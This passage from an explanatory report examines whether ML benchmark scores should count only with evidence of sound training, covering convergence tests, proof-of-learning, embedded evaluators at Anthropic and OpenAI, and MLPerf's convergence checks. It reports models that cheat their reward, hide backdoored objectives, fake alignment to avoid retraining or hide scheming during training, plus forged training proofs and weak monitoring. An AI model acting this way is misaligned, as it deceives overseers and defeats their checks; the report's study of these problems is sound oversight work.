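These cases show that a badly trained model can score well. We can't tell from them how often this happens, because researchers built most of these models to have the fault, and OpenAI probed three models on one benchmark. Nobody has audited a random sample of released models.

The main rival to a dependency rule is a better test of the finished model. For several of these faults, it would have been enough:

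| Problem | Test that would expose it | What the tester needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | Stress tests suited to the application | The conditions in which people will use the model |
| Contamination | New questions, kept private | That nobody has trained on them |
| Misalignment left after chat-style safety training | Agentic tasks | The kinds of work the model will do |
| Misalignment behind a trigger | Prompts containing the trigger | What was in the training data |
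| Concealed objective | Long and varied questioning, which often fails | Ideally, what was in the training data |

Better tests are clearly more useful than training evidence for detecting underspecification, since the training records of good and bad models look the same. They are probably more useful for contamination too, because writing new questions is easier than proving that an enormous training set contains no paraphrase of the old ones. In Anthropic's experiment, the agentic tests did reveal the models' problem.

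But good tests are hard to write. When OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The pass rate of leading models on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI later audited that benchmark too, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. Even finding the flaws took a lot of work, since five experienced engineers reviewed each suspect task.

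The case for training evidence is strongest in the last two rows of the table. A tester who had seen the poisonous recipes would know to ask about fishing, while one who hadn't could ask thousands of sensible questions and find nothing. But this is mainly a reason to give testers the training data so they can design better tests. Voiding the scores of developers who don't share it goes further, though it might be justified as a way to make them share it. None of these studies compared the two approaches, for instance by having some assessors void every score without a training record while others put the same effort into extra tests.

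## What counts as evidence that training was sound, and who can check it?

"Training was sound" is too broad for a gate to check. The definition of sound training contains four more specific claims about the training run, and a fifth links that run to the tested model.

| Claim | Usual record | What the record leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The developers used the right data | List of datasets, with sources and labelling rules | Whether the contents match the description |
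| They trained for the right objective | Loss function or reward program | Whether scoring well on it produces the behaviour they wanted |
| Training optimised the model adequately | Loss curves, settings and saved copies of the model | Whether a much better solution was within reach |
| The later test played no part in training | Search for overlaps, access log for the test files | Paraphrases, and answers copied from another model's outputs |
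| The tested model came out of this run | Version history and a digital fingerprint of the weights | Whether the software around the model was the same |

A raw record alone isn't evidence for any of these claims. In *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA report on machine learning in aircraft, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) define evidence as a by-product of development together with a verifiable statement of fact. By that standard, a loss curve counts as evidence only if the supplier adds such a statement, for instance that the loss changed by less than 0.1% over the last 5,000 steps. The researchers ask for data that are at least representative, relevant, complete and accurate, but don't address how much evidence is enough.

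For the pedestrian detector, an assessor might see from the dataset list that no images date from winter, but somebody would have to look at the images to find that the labellers missed everyone carrying an umbrella. The list may also omit earlier training data. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson point out in *Sufficiency of the learning process* that a complex model can take weeks to train on many processors, which makes it attractive to start from a model somebody else trained. If the supplier did that, its records cover only the last stage, and the test images could have been in the earlier data.

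The training objective is easier to inspect when the model learns from labelled examples. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, describe training as minimising an error function that engineers derive from the requirements, so an assessor can compare the two. In reinforcement learning, the reward program alone doesn't reveal which behaviour earned the rewards, so Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) recommends that outsiders also inspect rollouts, the records of the model's attempts during training. Suppose a model sometimes pretends to share its developers' aims to avoid being retrained. This is a warning even if it happens only in an artificial test, but if it happened during the model's actual training, the developers may have rewarded the pretence thousands of times.

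A model can be exposed to a test even if none of the test's questions enter its training data. During training, developers repeatedly check the model on validation data and adjust the settings. This is normal, but it is why Ashmore and colleagues require separate, independently produced data for the final verification. Apollo Research describes a larger version of this loop. When developers notice bad behaviour in a language model, they may repair the reward program and go back to an earlier copy of the model, or add training examples that discourage the behaviour. Each repair can be reasonable, but if developers continue until a particular test no longer detects a problem, they have in effect optimised the model for that test.

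A log of what the developers noticed and what they changed in response could reveal this. Apollo Research calls an outside check of such a log a process review. Apollo concedes that nobody yet knows how much of this pressure is acceptable, so a gate for it would have no agreed threshold.

The fifth claim is the easiest to check. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and it changes if any number in the file changes, so matching hashes show that the trained weights and the tested weights are the same. But engineers often compress a model to fit the chip in a car, which changes the weights. Agogino and colleagues therefore ask for evidence of performance from both the trained model and the executable version. Someone who can use a model only over the internet can't compute the hash and has to trust the company about which version answered.

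### When has training converged?

Adequate optimisation is the claim for which people most often want a simple numerical test. Let *L*(*t*) be the loss on validation data after *t* training steps. The developers choose a window of *W* steps and a tolerance ε. Training has converged at step *t* if

|*L*(*t* − *W*) − *L*(*t*)| / *L*(*t* − *W*) < ε

With *W* = 5,000 and ε = 0.1%, a fall in loss from 0.2000 to 0.1999 counts as convergence because the change is 0.05%, but a fall to 0.1990 doesn't because the change is 0.5%. The absolute value bars make the rule treat a rise like a fall, since a loss that is climbing hasn't settled either. As with Tan's tolerance for the wing spar, the developers have to fix *W* and ε beforehand.

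For supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, validation loss is the natural measure of sound training. Training loss is a poor substitute because it can keep falling while the model memorises the training examples and gets worse on new ones.

In reinforcement learning, developers usually track the average reward over many attempts, which is noisy. If a model succeeds 70% of the time and they sample 100 attempts, the standard error is about 4.6 percentage points, which is too large to check whether the average has stayed within a one-point tolerance. Reducing the standard error to one point takes 2,100 attempts. The model's own behaviour also determines what it learns from, so its reward can level off because it never tries a better approach. A high, flat reward curve may even mean the model has converged on cheating, as some of Jose and Stastny's models did.

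If models train by playing against each other, a steady score is almost no evidence that training was sound. A model that plays copies of itself wins about half its games whether it is a beginner or a champion. Two players who keep adapting to each other can also cycle through the same strategies without improving overall, as in rock-paper-scissors.

Exploitability, the amount an ideal opponent could gain against a player's current strategy, is a better measure. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock 40% of the time, and paper and scissors 30% each. The ideal opponent always plays paper, winning 40% of the rounds and losing 30%, so the exploitability is 0.1 points a round. It is zero at equilibrium, when the player chooses each option with a probability of one third. Nobody can compute the ideal opponent for large models, so developers have to train a challenger instead. If the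 challenger gains nothing, it may just be weak. Debate training, in which two models argue opposite sides before a judge, has this problem.

### Why a flat curve can mislead

The learning rate controls how far each step moves the weights, and a very low one can flatten the loss curve on its own. Suppose a model has one weight, *w*, and its loss is *w*², which is lowest when *w* is zero. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies *w* by 0.8, and the loss nearly disappears within 20 steps. With a learning rate of 0.00001, each step multiplies *w* by 0.99998, and the loss falls by only 0.04% over 10 steps. If a model counts as converged when its loss changes by less than 0.1% over 10 steps, this one would qualify despite having learned almost nothing.

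Developers of large models commonly lower the learning rate towards zero at the end of a run, so the loss curve flattens partly because of this choice. An assessor therefore needs the learning rates as well as the losses. Ashmore and colleagues note that there is no clear consensus on how to choose settings such as the learning rate, and that companies often treat them as confidential.

Training can also get stuck at a poor solution. If only 2% of the patches in the street images contain a pedestrian, a detector that always outputs "no pedestrian" is right 98% of the time. Small changes to its weights may not improve it, so the loss stays level until something larger changes.

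A model that memorises its training data can produce a loss curve that flattens at a reassuringly low level. Validation data normally reveal memorisation, but not if they contain near-copies of the training examples. This easily happens with video, where one frame may go into the training set and the next, almost identical frame into the validation set.

Even convergence to a good solution doesn't settle which solution the model has found, as the 50 image classifiers of D'Amour and colleagues showed.

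### Large language models stop when the budget runs out

A strict convergence rule would also void the scores of most large language models, because their developers don't train them until the loss stops falling. For a fixed amount of computing, a larger model stopped early usually reaches a lower loss than a smaller model trained to convergence. Developers therefore choose the model's size and the amount of training text in advance, and stop when the model has processed that amount. Some train a smaller model for longer because it is cheaper to run, but they too normally stop at a planned point.

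A formula shows how far from convergence such a model can be. Let *d* be the amount of training text as a multiple of the planned amount, and suppose the loss is

1.77 + 0.16 / *d*^0.28

DeepMind's published 2022 fit gives numbers close to these for Chinchilla, its language model with 70 billion weights. The loss is 1.93 at the planned stopping point. Training on twice as much text would lower it to about 1.90, an improvement of 1.5%.

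Whether this model has converged depends almost entirely on the window over which improvement is measured. Over the last 1% of training, the loss falls by only about 0.02%, so the model easily meets a tolerance of 0.1%. If the rule instead requires that doubling the text would improve the loss by less than 1%, the model needs more than four times the planned text to pass. With a tolerance of 0.1% per doubling, it needs almost 20,000 times the planned text. A rule that requires "evidence of convergence" without specifying the window and tolerance could therefore pass nearly every language model or void nearly every score.

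Voiding scores because training stopped early would also be hard to justify, since stopping early doesn't spoil a test the way leaked test data does. A language model that would have improved with more text is still the model people will use, and a sound test measures what it can do. Ashmore and colleagues describe engineers moving on when a model's performance is satisfactory, and they don't require it to be the best possible. In reinforcement learning, more training can do harm, because a model that keeps optimizing an imperfect reward may get better at exploiting its flaws.

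A more sensible gate would require evidence that training went as the developers planned. They could predict the final loss from smaller runs and compare the prediction with the actual loss. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. A loss well above the prediction could point to corrupted data or a bug in the code, and one well below it might mean that validation text had leaked into training. This check resembles Tan's comparison of a medium mesh with a fine one. But if the small runs and the large run share a mistake, such as the wrong data, the loss will match the prediction anyway.

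The gate could also require stable behaviour across checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. If the last three checkpoints refuse 98%, 84% and 96% of dangerous requests, the assessor has reason to doubt that the 96% would have held after another thousand training steps. The checkpoints already exist, so the test takes fairly little extra work.

Stability over the last few checkpoints isn't enough for some risks. Apollo Research is concerned about scheming, in which a model pursues its own goals and hides them from its developers. Signs of scheming might appear midway through training and disappear by the end because the model has learned to hide them. Apollo Research is very uncertain about this, but thinks scheming is likely to be substantially easier to detect during training than in the finished model. An assessor who shares that view would want checkpoints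 and raw reasoning traces from the whole later part of training.

Repeating the training run is the most direct way to check whether a result was luck. D'Amour and colleagues trained an image classifier 50 times, but nobody will train a leading language model that often. Developers could repeat only the later stages, which take less compute, with different random seeds. That would be worth doing, since changing only the seed greatly changed how misaligned one of Golechha and colleagues' models was.

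### Taking the developer's word

The simplest way to check these records is to ask the developers for a signed statement. They know the run best, and a false statement could expose them to legal action. Even outside reviews have relied partly on the developer's word. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced AI models, reviewed a pilot risk report from Anthropic. The non-public evidence consisted of existing internal documents, written answers to METR's questions and interviews with key employees. Such a reviewer can notice contradictions, but may never learn of a document the company doesn't mention.

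Apollo Research gives two reasons to want more than a developer's statement that training was sound. First, developers look mainly for faults that spoil the product, so they might miss a well-hidden fault that doesn't. Second, even a developer that investigated thoroughly would have trouble convincing anyone, because the proof is in records it can't publish.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that there is much to audit yet. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but it is hard to tell whether training taught the models to game them. She also notes that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about safety that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and she thinks sending in auditors before they do is premature. Separate claims about data, objective and exposure would give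 an auditor something definite to check, although whether an objective was the right one will remain a matter of judgement.

### Assessors inside the company

In autumn 2026 two leading developers began to let outsiders work inside their companies. This followed an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on the AI company Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught that incident, because it arose much earlier in development.

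Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had started to receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic doesn't want to publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it, such as training information, is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. Instead, it shows the information to evaluators and lets them publish their conclusions. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), evaluators with such access can watch models develop during training and follow the decisions behind them.

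A Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), says that six staff at METR, an outside evaluator, can see roughly what Anthropic's own risk team sees. The main exceptions are customer data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture (their internal design). Anthropic considers the architecture rarely relevant to risk and says it will share details when they are relevant. Anthropic can't veto publication of METR's risk analysis, but it can demand redactions in categories fixed beforehand, and it has the final say on what belongs in them. METR may state what access it actually had.

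Access to internal information can change an assessor's conclusions. In October, METR published a review of an Anthropic risk report, conducted under older terms that gave the company a veto. 春夏冬 reports that the unpublished version contained past examples of worrying behaviour and of how the monitoring had responded. After seeing them, METR judged that the monitoring was weaker, and that two routes to sabotaging safety research were riskier, than the public material suggested.

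Redaction can leave outsiders with little evidence to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it printed a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. In a letter to a British parliamentary committee, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, declined to supply the missing material and accepted that this makes it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The assessment was about the pace of research, but training records are just as sensitive.

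OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and involves four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the project most relevant to the second claim in the table, that the developers trained for the right objective. Six people will spend four months at OpenAI studying, among other questions, whether training gives models an incentive to subvert their developers' controls. According to details quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo Research will see selected checkpoints, relevant training data and records of the developers' interventions. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, with access to its checkpoints and rollouts.

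OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research may say so.

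Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, describes tighter limits in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Its complete report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Critics think OpenAI promised more. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, who objects that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. The messages matter as evidence about training because developers may discuss problems there that they never record in the official log.

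A dependency rule can work with evidence that the public never sees, provided that it names an assessor who has seen it and whose acceptance counts. Everyone else then has to trust the assessor as well as the developer, so the assessor's right to disclose what was missing is essential. If Apollo Research reports that OpenAI withheld the data from one stage of training, a buyer knows that the gate should stay shut for claims about that stage. None of these agreements contains such a rule, and no score at either company becomes void if an assessor is dissatisfied. (In Europe, the bodies that certify some high-risk AI systems have a legal right to see training data.)

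Assessors could also do some of this work without full access. Apollo Research suggests sending the developer questions for a model to answer about every training example. The developer runs the model on its own machines and returns only the scores. This protects the data, but the assessor has to trust that the developer included all of it, and would probably need to see some raw examples to write good questions.

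### Proving a training run by replaying it

A technical proof would reduce the need for trust. In proof-of-learning, developers save checkpoints throughout the run, together with the order of the data and the random settings. A verifier repeats the training between two checkpoints and checks that the result is close to the second one.

If a training run has 1,000 segments, replaying 10 of them takes about 1% of the original compute. If the developers falsified 50 segments, those 10 replays have about a 40% chance of catching at least one, and the verifier needs about 60 replays to raise that to 95%. If they falsified only one segment, 10 replays have a 1% chance of catching it, and one segment may be enough to train the model on the test questions. Replaying also requires a lot of storage. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about two terabytes at two bytes each, so 1,000 checkpoints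 need about two petabytes, plus space for the extra values that the training program uses.

A replay may not exactly reproduce the original training run, because computer chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order of the calculations, and these differences grow during training. The verifier therefore has to allow some mismatch, which a cheat can exploit. Researchers have forged proofs for small image classifiers with less computing than honest training would have taken. They have also found that a different batch of examples can sometimes produce almost the same change in the weights. A developer might therefore be able to train on test images and name other images in the record.

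Proof-of-training-data tries to close these gaps. Before the verifier chooses what to check, the developers publish a hash of the data, the code and the checkpoints, so that they can't alter any of them later without detection. A model tends to do unusually well on examples it has just trained on, so if a checkpoint shows no such advantage on the examples that the developers list for that stage, the list is probably false. This test works better against wholesale substitution than against a few added examples, whose effect may be too faint to notice.

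Publishing the hash early also helps rule out exposure to the test questions. If the developers published it before anyone wrote the questions, the questions can't be in the hashed data, though the verifier still has to establish that the developers trained only on that data.

Both methods require the verifier to handle the data and the model, which brings back the problem of secrecy. A zero-knowledge proof would prove, without revealing the data, that each training step followed the stated procedure. But generating one takes far more computation than the training it verifies, which is a serious obstacle for large models.

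Even a perfect proof would establish only that the training record is true. If Dubiński and colleagues submitted an honest log of the run with the poisonous fish recipes, every segment would replay correctly, but someone would still have to read the recipes to judge whether the training was sound.

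## Which fields already reject results that lack such evidence?

The assessors now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI can't void a score, but some other fields reject results that lack evidence of how they were produced. The example closest to machine learning is MLPerf Training, a benchmark run by MLCommons, an engineering consortium with more than 125 members. Companies compete to train standard models as fast as possible. The score measures the computer rather than the model, but it counts only if the submitter can show that training went as it should.

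### A fast computer still has to train the model

Speed alone is easy to inflate. Dell's *MLPerf Training introduction* points out that a company can process more examples per second just by raising the batch size, the number of examples the model handles before each update to its weights. Larger batches keep the chips busy, but the model may then need more examples to learn the same thing. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) reports that ResNet-50, an image classifier, needed about 64 passes over its training images with batches of roughly 4,000, and could need more than 80 with batches of 16,000.

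Chips also work faster with coarsely rounded numbers. The damage from rounding may appear only after tens of passes over the data, so a short speed test would not detect it. With some number formats, the model never catches up with one trained on more precise numbers.

MLPerf therefore times training from when the system first accesses the data until the model reaches a set quality on validation data. For ResNet-50, the target was 74.9% of images classified correctly in the benchmark's first round and was later raised to 75.9%. A system that processes images quickly but never gets past 74% receives no time.

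One run isn't enough, because the random seed affects how long training takes. Mattson and colleagues saw considerable variation when training a program to play Go, even with a fixed seed. They chose five runs for vision tasks, so that 90% of entries from the same system would fall within 5%, and ten runs for other tasks, so that 90% would fall within 10%.

The required number of runs now varies more by task. For the 2023 round, Dell lists 40 runs for a medical imaging task and three for a large language model. According to MLCommons' *Contributing*, a guide for people who write the benchmark programs, the imaging task requires more runs because it has a very small dataset and erratic results, while the largest models require fewer because they are very expensive to run.

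MLPerf drops the fastest and slowest runs and averages the rest. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* estimates that the averaged results still vary by very roughly ±2.5% for imaging tasks and ±5% for other tasks.

### Learning suspiciously fast

The quality target stops companies from trading accuracy for speed, but they could still improve the training method and credit the gain to their chip. MLPerf therefore has an open division for new methods and a closed division for comparing hardware and software, where everyone must train a model that is mathematically equivalent to a reference program.

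A faster chip shortens each training step but shouldn't reduce the number of steps, because the arithmetic is supposed to be the same. If a company's model reaches the target after far fewer examples than the reference program needed, something other than the hardware has probably changed. The cause could be a different setting, a different order of the data or a lucky set of seeds.

MLPerf checks for this with reference convergence points, which record how many examples the reference program needed to converge. A benchmark usually requires 10 runs from each submitter, and MLCommons asks for at least twice as many reference runs as the benchmark requires, with different seeds and at three or more batch sizes. Under the standard timetable in MLPerf's submission rules, the reference points are ready 12 weeks before companies submit their results, so the threshold is set before anyone sees a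 result it could exclude.

A failed check from October 2025 shows the arithmetic. The benchmark uses the design of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta with 8 billion weights, and trains it from random starting weights until its validation loss falls to 3.3. Submitters may tune three settings: the batch size, the learning rate and the length of the warm-up, an opening stage in which the learning rate gradually rises. At a batch size of 32, the reference program had these results:

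| Training samples needed to reach the target | Number of reference runs |
|---|---|
| 196,608 | 3 |
| 208,896 | 8 |
| 221,184 | 5 |
| 233,472 | 4 |

The mean is 215,040 samples and the standard deviation is 11,977. A submitted average can fall somewhat below that mean by luck, so the checker allows a margin. Let *m* be the reference mean, *s* the standard deviation, *n*₁ the number of reference runs and *n*₂ the number of submitted runs. The permitted minimum is

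*m* − *t* × *s* × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)

The multiplier *t* comes from a standard statistical test. Its value here is 1.711, chosen so that a submitter whose training really matches the reference would fall below the minimum about 5% of the time. Dropping the fastest and slowest runs leaves 18 of the 20 reference runs and 8 of the 10 submitted ones. The minimum is therefore

215,040 − 1.711 × 11,977 × √(1/18 + 1/8) ≈ 206,333

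This matches the minimum in the checker's log, which also records the margin as a maximum speed-up of 1.042 (215,040 divided by 206,333).

The submitted runs averaged 180,576 samples, 16% and nearly seven standard errors below the reference mean, so luck is not a plausible explanation. The checker returned an error.

The test detects only training that is too fast. A model that needs 250,000 samples passes, since the extra samples already lengthen the submitter's training time. The test also tends to miss small advantages. With these numbers, a trick that saved 2% of the samples would usually pass, but one that saved 10% almost never would.

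### Rejecting a time or correcting it

According to MLCommons' *MLPerf Logging*, every submission has to pass a program called the package checker, which runs the convergence check along with several others. A submission that fails the convergence check can't go ahead as it is. Its time is void, in the sense used for the pedestrian detector, but this doesn't mean that the hardware is slow. The company can change its settings and train again.

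MLCommons applies a milder remedy, scaling, to results that converged in fewer passes over the data than the reference with the same settings. It adjusts the time to what it would have been with the expected amount of training. Suppose a company's runs average 210,000 samples and 20 minutes. The sample count is above the minimum of 206,333 but below the reference mean of 215,040, so MLCommons multiplies the time by 215,040/210,000, which gives about 20.5 minutes.

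Corrections of this size can affect the ranking. Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Dive into AMD MLPerf Training v5.1 Submission*, report a gap of only 6% between AMD's MI355X chip and Nvidia's B200 on the Llama 3.1 8B benchmark. If one company had used the submitted runs from the failed check and the other had matched the reference, the difference in samples alone would have changed their relative speed by 19%, more than three times the gap between the chips.

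Scaling differs from discounting because a scaled time gets a new value and then counts in full. Scaling works because training time is roughly proportional to the number of samples, so the size of the unfair advantage is known. Nobody has a comparable factor for a pedestrian detector whose test images leaked into training, so its 97% score might correspond to 96% or 60% on new images.

### When the reference is wrong

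The October failure came to light because a participant thought that the reference was at fault. psyhtest, in *Llama3.1-8B converges faster than the RCPs*, reported that the model learned faster than the reference convergence points (RCPs), at least at a batch size of 32, and gave the failed check as one example. (The post describes 206,300 samples as the mean, but in the log this is the permitted minimum.)

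psyhtest listed two proposed workarounds. Submitters could slow their own training down by lengthening the warm-up to about 16,000 samples, as in the reference runs, and adjusting the learning rate. Or Nvidia could supply new reference points by early the following week.

The first suggestion would have made the training worse in order to make the result valid. This has some logic in a hardware contest, because the chips still get a fair comparison if everyone trains equally inefficiently. A better warm-up is an improvement in training, which the closed division is not supposed to measure. But the warm-up is one of the three settings that submitters may tune. MLCommons permits tuning only as long as the model's behavior still matches the reference points, so a badly tuned reference takes away most of that freedom.

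Later evidence supports the complaint. MLCommons' guide lists reference averages of 161,587 samples for a batch size of 16 and 226,714 for 64, but none for 32. Linear interpolation gives about 183,300 for 32. The submitted average of 180,576 is only 1.5% below that and would probably have passed. The old reference average for 32 was nearly as high as the new one for 64, although smaller batches normally need fewer samples.

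The working group also discussed the problem late, on October 2. The results came out on November 12, so on MLPerf's usual schedule the submission deadline would have been about two weeks after that discussion. Replacing a reference at that stage may be better than keeping a bad one, but it weakens the protection that comes from setting the threshold early. It also matters who supplies the replacement, since Nvidia competes in the benchmark.

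The checker already has a procedure for removing reference points that look too slow, called pruning. It draws a straight line between the points on either side and removes the middle one if it lies above the line. A reported programming error made this procedure stop too soon. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reference needs the following amounts of training:

| Batch size | Thousands of samples needed | Decision with the error | Correct decision |
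|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | Keep | Keep |
| 200 | 118 | Keep | Remove |
| 300 | 140 | Remove | Remove |
| 400 | 130 | Keep | Keep |

At a batch size of 200, the line between the neighbouring points passes through 120, so the program keeps the value of 118. At 300, the line passes through 124, so the program removes the value of 140. The neighbours of the point at 200 are now the points at 100 and 400, and the line between them passes through 110 at that batch size, so 118 is too high. The program should have rechecked 118 after removing 140, but it did not.

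A company that trains with a batch size of 200 and needs 111,000 samples is just above the correct reference of 110,000. Against the uncorrected reference of 118,000, it looks 6% too fast. If the permitted speed-up were 1.042, as in the Llama case, the company would fail a check that it should have passed. The checker might accept a slightly slower run but then scale up its time unnecessarily.

Both errors make the reference too slow, which makes honest companies look suspicious. A reference that is too fast would let unfair advantages through, and companies have much less reason to report it because the checker never gives them an error.

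### What the convergence check protects

MLPerf's gate keeps comparisons fair by ensuring that two companies did nearly the same work before anyone compares their times. It doesn't test whether the finished model is safe or useful. If the reference program trained a model to give dangerous advice, every submitter would have to match that behaviour to enter the closed division.

MLPerf's submission rules fit this purpose. Competing companies sit on the review committee and may vote on their own submissions, on the theory that their interests will balance. The committee can waive a problem that changes performance by less than 2% or leaves the ranking the same. By a two-thirds vote, it can depart from the rules or exclude a submission that conflicts with the aim of fair and useful results. If a vote is tied and no neutral official can break the tie, a random number generator is used. Rivals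 have a strong incentive to catch each other cheating at speed, but they would have less reason to object to a safety problem they all shared.

MLPerf also uses "convergence" differently, counting a model as converged once it reaches the target, even if the model is still improving quickly. MLCommons sets targets just after the bend in the learning curve because, on the flat part, a tiny difference in accuracy can correspond to a huge difference in training time, which would make the times too noisy to compare.

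Arunachalam and colleagues describe the Llama 3.1 8B benchmark as representing an early part of training. The reference mean for reaching its target is 215,040 samples, or about 1.8 billion tokens (pieces of words). Meta trained the original model on about 15 trillion tokens, more than 8,000 times as many. A model that passes MLPerf's convergence check is therefore far from fully trained, and its loss curve would not satisfy a gate that required a plateau.

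*RSIBench-Infra* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark in which AI agents try to make training and inference software faster, compares the training process more closely. For the training tasks, it replays fixed inputs through the modified software and compares the loss and the overall size of the weight gradient (which the training program uses to adjust the weights) with the original at each step. A speed-up counts only if the results stay close enough. This can catch a change to the training that happens to end at the same quality, which a quality target alone would miss.

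An agent that fails the check gets a speed-up of zero. Wu and colleagues include that zero in the agent's median, so they treat the result as a failure rather than as void. But when Claude Opus 5.5 ran into safety-policy errors on ten of the 20 tasks, they left those tasks out of its average. This distinction is reasonable, since an agent is responsible for software that no longer trains the model properly but not for tasks it never got to finish.

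### Computer simulation

Engineers who simulate air or water flow have faced a similar problem for longer. They have to divide the flow into small cells, as with Tan's wing spar, before a computer can solve the equations. The answer can be wrong because the equations describe the flow badly or because the cells are too large for an accurate solution.

These errors can cancel. Suppose a wind tunnel measures a drag coefficient of 0.500 for a car, and a simulation on a coarse grid gives 0.495. As the engineer refines the grid, the answer settles at 0.450. The equations underestimate the drag by 10%, and the coarse grid's error offset almost all of that. If the engineer now changes the shape of the car, there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel again.

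Engineers check a numerical solution for error, which they call verification, before comparing it with experiment, which they call validation. Verification comes first because without it, a good validation result could mean either that the equations are right or that two mistakes happened to cancel.

In 1986 an editorial policy by Patrick Roache, Kirti Ghia and Frank White committed the *Journal of Fluids Engineering* to rejecting papers with numerical solutions unless the authors had systematically tested for this kind of error and estimated their accuracy. A single calculation on a fixed grid was not enough. Reasonable agreement with experiment was not enough either, especially if the model had adjustable parameters that the authors could tune until it agreed. The editors knew that a thorough study could be expensive and that engineers would go on using single grids in everyday work, but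 they would not publish the results.

The policy let authors choose a method, and they reported grid studies in ways that were hard to compare. One paper might halve the size of its cells and another reduce it by a tenth. A small change in the result means much less in the second paper, because its two grids are almost the same. In 1994 Roache proposed the grid convergence index to put such studies on a common scale.

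Suppose the coarse grid has cells *r* times as wide as the fine one, and the error is proportional to the cell width raised to the power *p*. If the error on the fine grid is *E*, the error on the coarse grid is *r*^*p* × *E*. The two answers therefore differ by (*r*^*p* − 1) × *E*. The engineer can measure this difference and divide by *r*^*p* − 1 to estimate *E*. Roache's index adds a safety factor, *Fs*:

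GCI = *Fs* × |*e*| / (*r*^*p* − 1)

Here *e* is the difference between the two grids' answers as a fraction of the fine grid's answer. Suppose the fine grid gives 0.970 and the coarse grid 0.960, with *r* = 2, *p* = 2 and *Fs* = 1.25. Then |*e*| is 0.010/0.970, or about 1.03%. Dividing by 3 gives an estimated error of 0.34%, and multiplying by the safety factor of 1.25 raises this to 0.43%. The engineer would report 0.970 with a numerical uncertainty of about 0.004.

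The value of *p* needs checking, because a method with *p* = 2 in theory may have a lower *p* on a difficult flow. A third grid, with cells twice as wide as the second grid's, can test this. If the result on that grid is 0.920, the change from the third grid to the second is four times the change from the second to the first, which confirms that *p* is 2. If the result is 0.940, the change is only twice as large, so *p* is 1 and the index triples to 1.29%. Roache recommended a safety factor of 1.25 when at least three grids support the estimate and 3 when only two do.

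The same formula helps explain why a flat curve is less reassuring for a language model than for a simulation. In the Chinchilla formula from the discussion of training evidence, the part of the loss that more text can remove shrinks with an exponent of only 0.28. With *r* = 2 and *p* = 0.28, *r*^*p* − 1 is 0.214, so the remaining distance to the limit is almost five times the improvement from the last doubling of text. For the simulation with *p* = 2, the remaining distance is a third of the last change. A convergence threshold that is strict for a grid simulation can therefore be very lenient for a language model.

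The journal's rule required an estimate of the error but set no maximum. A paper with a numerical uncertainty of 10% could still be useful if the experiment was equally rough, and readers could give its results less weight. Without an estimate, the paper was unacceptable because readers could not tell how much weight to give it.

### Clinical laboratories

US clinical laboratories apply a gate every day. Under federal regulation 42 CFR 493.1256, a laboratory that measures the amount of a substance in patients' samples must normally also run two control materials with different concentrations on each day of testing. For a test with a yes-or-no answer, it runs a positive and a negative control. The controls must meet the laboratory's criteria, and the manufacturer's where they apply, before the laboratory reports any patient's result. (The simplest tests are exempt, and laboratories can use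 approved alternatives that provide equivalent quality.)

Suppose a glucose control normally reads 100 milligrams per decilitre with a standard deviation of 2, and the laboratory accepts anything within three standard deviations, from 94 to 106. One morning the control reads 109. A patient's result of 92 from the same run may be correct, but the laboratory must find the problem and show that the analyser works before it releases any results.

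The limits involve the same compromise as MLPerf's permitted speed-up. If the laboratory accepted only readings within two standard deviations, a properly working analyser would fail at least one of its two controls on about 9% of days. With three standard deviations, this falls to about 0.5%, but the laboratory is slower to notice a small drift. Even a perfect control result can't show that a tube has the wrong patient's name on it.

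### Why these gates work

These fields can enforce their rules because they have a known reference for comparison, a practical way to repeat the process, and either a numerical limit on disagreement or a measure of it.

| Field | Known reference | Affordable repeat | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLPerf Training | The reference program's earlier runs | Several more training runs | Minimum number of samples |
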